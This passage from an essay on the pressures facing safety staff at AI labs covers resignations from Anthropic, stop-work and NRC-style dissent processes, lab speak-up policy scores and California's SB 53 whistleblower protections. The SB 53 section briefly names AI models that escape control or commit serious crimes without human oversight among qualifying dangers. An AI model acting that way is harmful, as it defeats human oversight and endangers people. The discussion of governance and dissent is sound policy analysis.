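According to Lichtenberg, politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development, so the bill can't be credited to Coxon. Coxon was disappointed, and told his Stanford audience of about 200 that he still felt he was "shouting into the wind". He also said that protesting against companies was less effective than organising nationally,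 but ten days later he joined the protest outside Anthropic.

### Zarkesh's letter and the decision to speak later

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic shortly before Coxon but waited about three months to say why. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes joining the company in October 2024, working on training models to use computers, and later leading an internal team that built research infrastructure. Like Coxon, Zarkesh did not work in safety. The letter appeared on 26 November, a week after Anthropic's shares began trading.

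The letter is gentle. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic hires altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, but thinks the trouble follows from those good intentions. Employees who think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic at first wondered whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think that pushing forward was desirable. The bar for any decision that might make the company fall behind seemed disturbingly high to Zarkesh.

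Former colleagues might find this easier to hear than a charge of recklessness, because it does not question their motives. They could still reply that a company that falls behind loses influence over the others, and that Zarkesh has not shown that the race caused any particular safety decision to go wrong. The letter had been public for little more than a week by early December, which is too short to judge its effect.

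Zarkesh had already left Anthropic and could no longer be fired or denied a promotion. Speaking could still mean losing friends, and perhaps money, since Zarkesh had stayed well beyond the six months that Coxon said employees need for their shares to vest.

For safety staff who believe, as Marks does, that their research makes a catastrophe less likely, resigning in protest would also mean giving up that work. Coxon had no such reason to stay, since he thought his work contributed to the danger. This may partly explain why two of the best-known departures of 2026 came from people outside safety teams, while Hubinger, Marks and Benton made their statements and kept their jobs.

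Sharma, who did work in safety, also chose how much to say. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had wanted to say goodbye honestly before a period of quiet and had not expected so many people to read his resignation letter. Podcasts and news programmes invited him to appear, and the attention convinced him to use his voice carefully. He explained his reticence by saying he wanted some peace, though an outsider might suspect a contract or a threat.

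Zarkesh's delay doesn't quite fit the idea of a hidden opinion either. Zarkesh left with reservations and was surprised by how much they grew over hundreds of later conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. Even a perfectly anonymous survey of Anthropic's staff in the spring might have recorded only mild doubt from Zarkesh.

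## What can reduce the pressure

Companies can change when their safety staff first see a model and who decides on its release, and critics can change how they treat lab employees. Each measure deals with only part of the pressure, because companies can't repair their staff's friendships and critics can't move launch dates. Nobody appears to have tried any of these measures on lab safety staff and measured the result, so the best evidence comes from an American nuclear regulator, which has asked its staff about formal dissent since the 1990s.

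### Early involvement and the power to stop

In the interview studies, late reviews caused much of the friction, so the obvious remedy is to bring reviewers in sooner. If a product manager agrees in March that a certain test result will mean a delay, it is harder to blame the tester for the delay in June. But a researcher who has spent months with a team may start to care about meeting its launch date, so someone from outside the team should check the final result.

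A company could also give safety staff some power to stop work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) imagines a US government project to build very advanced AI, and proposes that any member of its technical staff could have a training run halted by asking a designated senior colleague to do it. The person who asked might have to justify the request in writing within the hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would settle any remaining dispute.

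The idea comes from other industries. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and airlines train junior crew members to speak up to their captains. If stopping is routine, a junior employee can raise an alarm without first winning the argument. A rule like this might have prevented the slow response to an alarm at OpenAI that David Robinson described.

A factory worker can usually point to the faulty part, but AI researchers may disagree about whether a strange result is a fault at all. Hastings-Woodhouse also recognises that someone could use the power to pause work as sabotage, and suggests a weaker version in which staff request a pause and a separate team quickly reviews the request.

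Giving safety staff more power over releases could expose them to more criticism from outside the company. Most of them can now truthfully tell a campaigner that somebody else approved the release, which a researcher with a vote could not do. Keeping a panel's votes secret would protect its members, but nobody outside would know if any of them had objected.

### Formal dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

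The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, regulates civilian nuclear power. Its staff can file a Differing Professional Opinion, a formal objection to a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted. The agency's directive, NRC (2023), sets out the steps:

1. The employee first discusses the disagreement informally, usually with a supervisor.
2. If that fails, the employee fills in a form that describes the agency's position, the objection, the likely consequences of ignoring it, and some alternatives. The employee can also suggest people to review it.
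3. An employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to submit the form and pass messages back and forth. The agency does not promise that the name will stay secret.
4. The programme's manager checks that the objection qualifies and may arrange a meeting to settle it quickly.
5. If the meeting fails, a panel of about three people investigates, normally including someone the employee suggested. Panel members should have no authority over the employee and, where possible, no part in the original decision.
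6. The panel reports to a senior manager, who can reject its recommendations but must give the employee reasons.
7. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

Under the directive, the panel should not consider the employee's qualifications or possible motives. That rule could help a safety researcher whose colleagues think of her as a doomer, because the panel would have to address her test results. Other people would also help her defend them.

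The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for reviewing staff objections has been slow. The 2023 target was 135 business days, or about six months, and an appeal could add another 77. In March 2026 the agency cut the main target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The agency now ranks objections by their importance to safety, and reviewers set their other work aside.

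For a dispute before a launch, a lab would do better to copy the NRC's other route, non-concurrence, which lets staff object while a decision is still in draft. The new target for this process is 11 to 15 business days, and two trials took 7.5 business days on average. The agency's executive director for operations said reviews would be just as thorough, but two trials are too few to show that.

### Whether dissenters suffer for it

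NRC staff use the two routes about ten times a year or less, though the agency makes thousands of decisions. This may be because informal discussion settles nearly every disagreement, or because people are afraid to file.

Some staff are probably afraid to use non-concurrence, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for dissent. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a 2013 survey of people who had used it. Of these, 75 per cent said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities, and a quarter said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32 per cent thought the agency had fully considered their views before it decided.

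These are the impressions of people who chose to answer, and there can't have been many, since few people file objections. The agency's inspector general had looked into the complaints about performance reviews in 2010. Several people's ratings had dropped right after they objected, but the inspector general could not show that the objection was the reason. An agency spokesman pointed to a division chief who had filed an objection and kept his management job, though that might not reassure a junior engineer.

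Surveys of the whole staff are more encouraging. An internal study released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) reports that 77 per cent of employees in 2015 thought it was safe to speak up, compared with 45 per cent in 1998. About 62 per cent were willing to use one of the formal routes. Roughly 15 per cent were not, and most of those, about one employee in eight overall, feared negative consequences. The study concluded that the data did not show that reprisal was pervasive.

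Dave Lochbaum, who worked for the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, read the same study as proof that the agency had a problem. *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) includes figures that the agency had blacked out, which anonymous sources supplied. In 2016, every respondent who had filed a Differing Professional Opinion reported a negative consequence, though Lochbaum acknowledged that there may have been only one such respondent.

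The most relevant finding for lab staff, though not quantified, is that some dissenters told the agency their coworkers had shunned them. A panel can require a manager to answer an objection but can't make colleagues friendly to the person who raised it. A lab that copied the process might see more resentment than the NRC, which has no product to sell and whose staff have no shares in one. The lab could check by comparing the later ratings and promotions of people who objected with those of similar colleagues who didn't.

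### How the labs' speak-up policies score

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). One criterion was whether the framework helps staff to speak up. The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent. A score of 0 means the framework does not mention the subject, 25 means partial coverage with few details, 50 means decent coverage with important gaps, and 90 means comprehensive detail. Firm promises earn more than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher gave the first scores for this part of the study and two others reviewed them.

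Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent on speaking up. Microsoft and xAI scored 75 per cent. OpenAI scored 25 per cent because it mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Stelling and colleagues put almost all the others, including Google DeepMind, at 10 per cent or lower. They count eight companies at that level, but by their own figures there can be at most seven.

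Anthropic earned its score by promising an anonymous way to report breaches of its scaling policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the complaint concerned the executive in charge of the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. These promises are from the May 2025 version of the policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to treat G42's score with caution.

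A high score shows that a company has made a promise in writing, not that it keeps it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed to sharing test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. A low score can also be misleading, since a company may treat dissenters well without having published anything about it.

Most of these policies are also narrower than the NRC's process. They let an employee report that the company has broken its own rules, but a researcher may think the company is following rules that are too weak. She needs someone with the authority to consider her argument. Seven of the 12 companies' frameworks scored 10 per cent or lower on having anyone whose job is to challenge management's decisions, and none scored above 50 per cent.

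### What whistleblower law covers

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was the first in the state to protect some AI employees who report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. According to the text on FindLaw, as of 1 January 2026, a developer may not punish these employees for reporting such a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform their directors every quarter.

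The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the protection's limits. For dangers that break no law, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes most safety staff, but courts may have to decide who qualifies. The danger must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage, and in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A researcher who just thinks a launch is rushed would struggle to meet that standard.

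Any employee can report a violation of the law, and the largest developers violate SB 53 if they don't follow their own published frameworks. This gives the frameworks some force, but it's hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to do something "as appropriate".

If the company retaliates, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. A court can block the punishment while the case continues and award legal fees if the employee wins. The state can fine the company at most $10,000, which is a trivial amount for a large lab.

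The law doesn't cover contractors, and a list of amendments from the California Assembly includes their removal. It also doesn't cover relatives, though the European Union's rules do. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the omission of relatives matters in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI and one may keep quiet to protect the other's job.

SB 53's list of people an employee can report to does not include journalists, campaigners or outside safety organisations. The law therefore offers little help to someone accused of sharing information with an outside group, as OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed of doing.

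Whistleblower law does even less about coldness, because it restricts the employer. A researcher can challenge a manager's decision to demote her after she contacts the attorney general, but if her teammates stop asking her to lunch, there may be no decision to challenge. The NRC study similarly distinguishes retaliation, which is illegal action by an employer, from harassment by colleagues, which may be too mild to break any law. No reasonable law would forbid an activist to end a friendship with someone whose job they think is wrong.

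### What individuals can do for themselves

In a comment on Elmore's April 2025 post, which told lab employees to quit, a commenter named Jason asked how people who took the jobs anyway could protect their judgement. He asked whether it would help to live well below their salary, have friends outside the company, or announce in advance what would make them leave. He was open to the answer that nothing would work.

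Saving money is the most straightforward way to reduce the pressure. Suppose two researchers each take home $300,000 a year. One spends $270,000 and saves $30,000, which would pay for about six weeks without a job. The other spends $100,000 and saves enough for two years, so can more easily risk annoying a manager. But savings don't remove the temptation to protect the value of unsold shares. Elmore made the related point that when people invest in AI companies, the companies' success becomes partly their own.

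Friends outside the company can make it less frightening to fall out with coworkers. But if a researcher's outside friends all belong to PauseAI, she has exchanged one source of pressure for another, and if they all work at other labs, they may share her colleagues' assumptions. Some friends with no strong opinion about her job, such as neighbours or people from a choir, would protect her better.

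Jason suggested that employees name "yellow lines" that would make them seriously reconsider the job and "red lines" that would make them resign. A vague line such as "if the company becomes reckless" is nearly useless, because an employee can always take it to mean something worse than whatever has just happened. A better one would be "if the company releases a model without the safeguards that its own framework requires". An employee whose yellow line was a change to Anthropic's original promise to pause would have had to reconsider the job in February 2026, when the promise changed.

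A researcher who publicly lists the conditions under which she might quit has something to tell friends who keep asking why she hasn't. But her manager may hesitate to give her an important project, and critics may insist that the company has met one of her conditions when she thinks it hasn't. She could avoid some of these problems by sharing the list only with two or three trusted friends, at least one of whom disagrees with her about the company.

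### What critics can do differently

Critics who want to change a lab without making its safety staff miserable can criticise the company's decisions. Staff can use detailed criticism to argue for changes inside the company, which they can't do with a post that calls them sellouts. When Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks, they quoted each one, explained every mark and suggested improvements. A safety researcher at OpenAI could show her managers the 25 per cent score and ask them to add a promise against retaliation.

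The NRC's rules for dissenters would also suit critics fairly well. Employees filling out the form are supposed to avoid naming individuals and leave out derogatory remarks, and the panel ignores motives. Critics sometimes need to name a chief executive, who makes decisions as a named person and should answer for them, but they rarely have that reason to name a junior tester. Defenders of shaming would reply that companies can't build anything without employees, and that everyone inside an institution can easily ignore criticism of it. That argument is fair for people who make the decisions or promote the company in public, but much weaker for people who do neither.

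Critics who want someone to resign can offer help that makes leaving easier, in addition to demands like Elmore's "Wake up and quit," which make staying more unpleasant. They might offer a lawyer to read the employee's contract, a few months' pay, or an introduction to another employer. This help would probably matter most to junior staff and to people whose visas depend on their jobs. It would do little for a well-paid researcher who stays because she believes in the work, and repeated offers might reasonably annoy her. Someone could test whether such help affects decisions to leave by offering a few grants to people who want to go, then asking recipients whether they would have left anyway.

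### Whether less pressure would mean less scrutiny

Some of the pressure is useful. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected to the rhetoric of Elmore's post but still wanted people to have access to the view that lab staff are a supervillain's henchmen, because it could help them notice things they might otherwise miss. A researcher whose friends all admire her employer may never have to explain why her work doesn't simply help the company sell a dangerous product. Product colleagues' questions about what a delay would achieve can also lead to a better test.

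Savings and a fair appeal process make it less risky for staff to answer these arguments honestly, while still letting people make them. Other changes could go too far. If critics stopped asking lab employees about their jobs, or managers told engineers never to question a safety test, the staff would have an easier time but might do worse work.

Some people are also uncomfortable because they have good reason to doubt they should be in the job, and making them more comfortable could keep them there. A company that judged these measures by staff happiness or resignations could therefore mistake complacency for success. It would learn more by counting how often safety staff object to a decision, how often they get a reasoned answer, and how often the decision changes.
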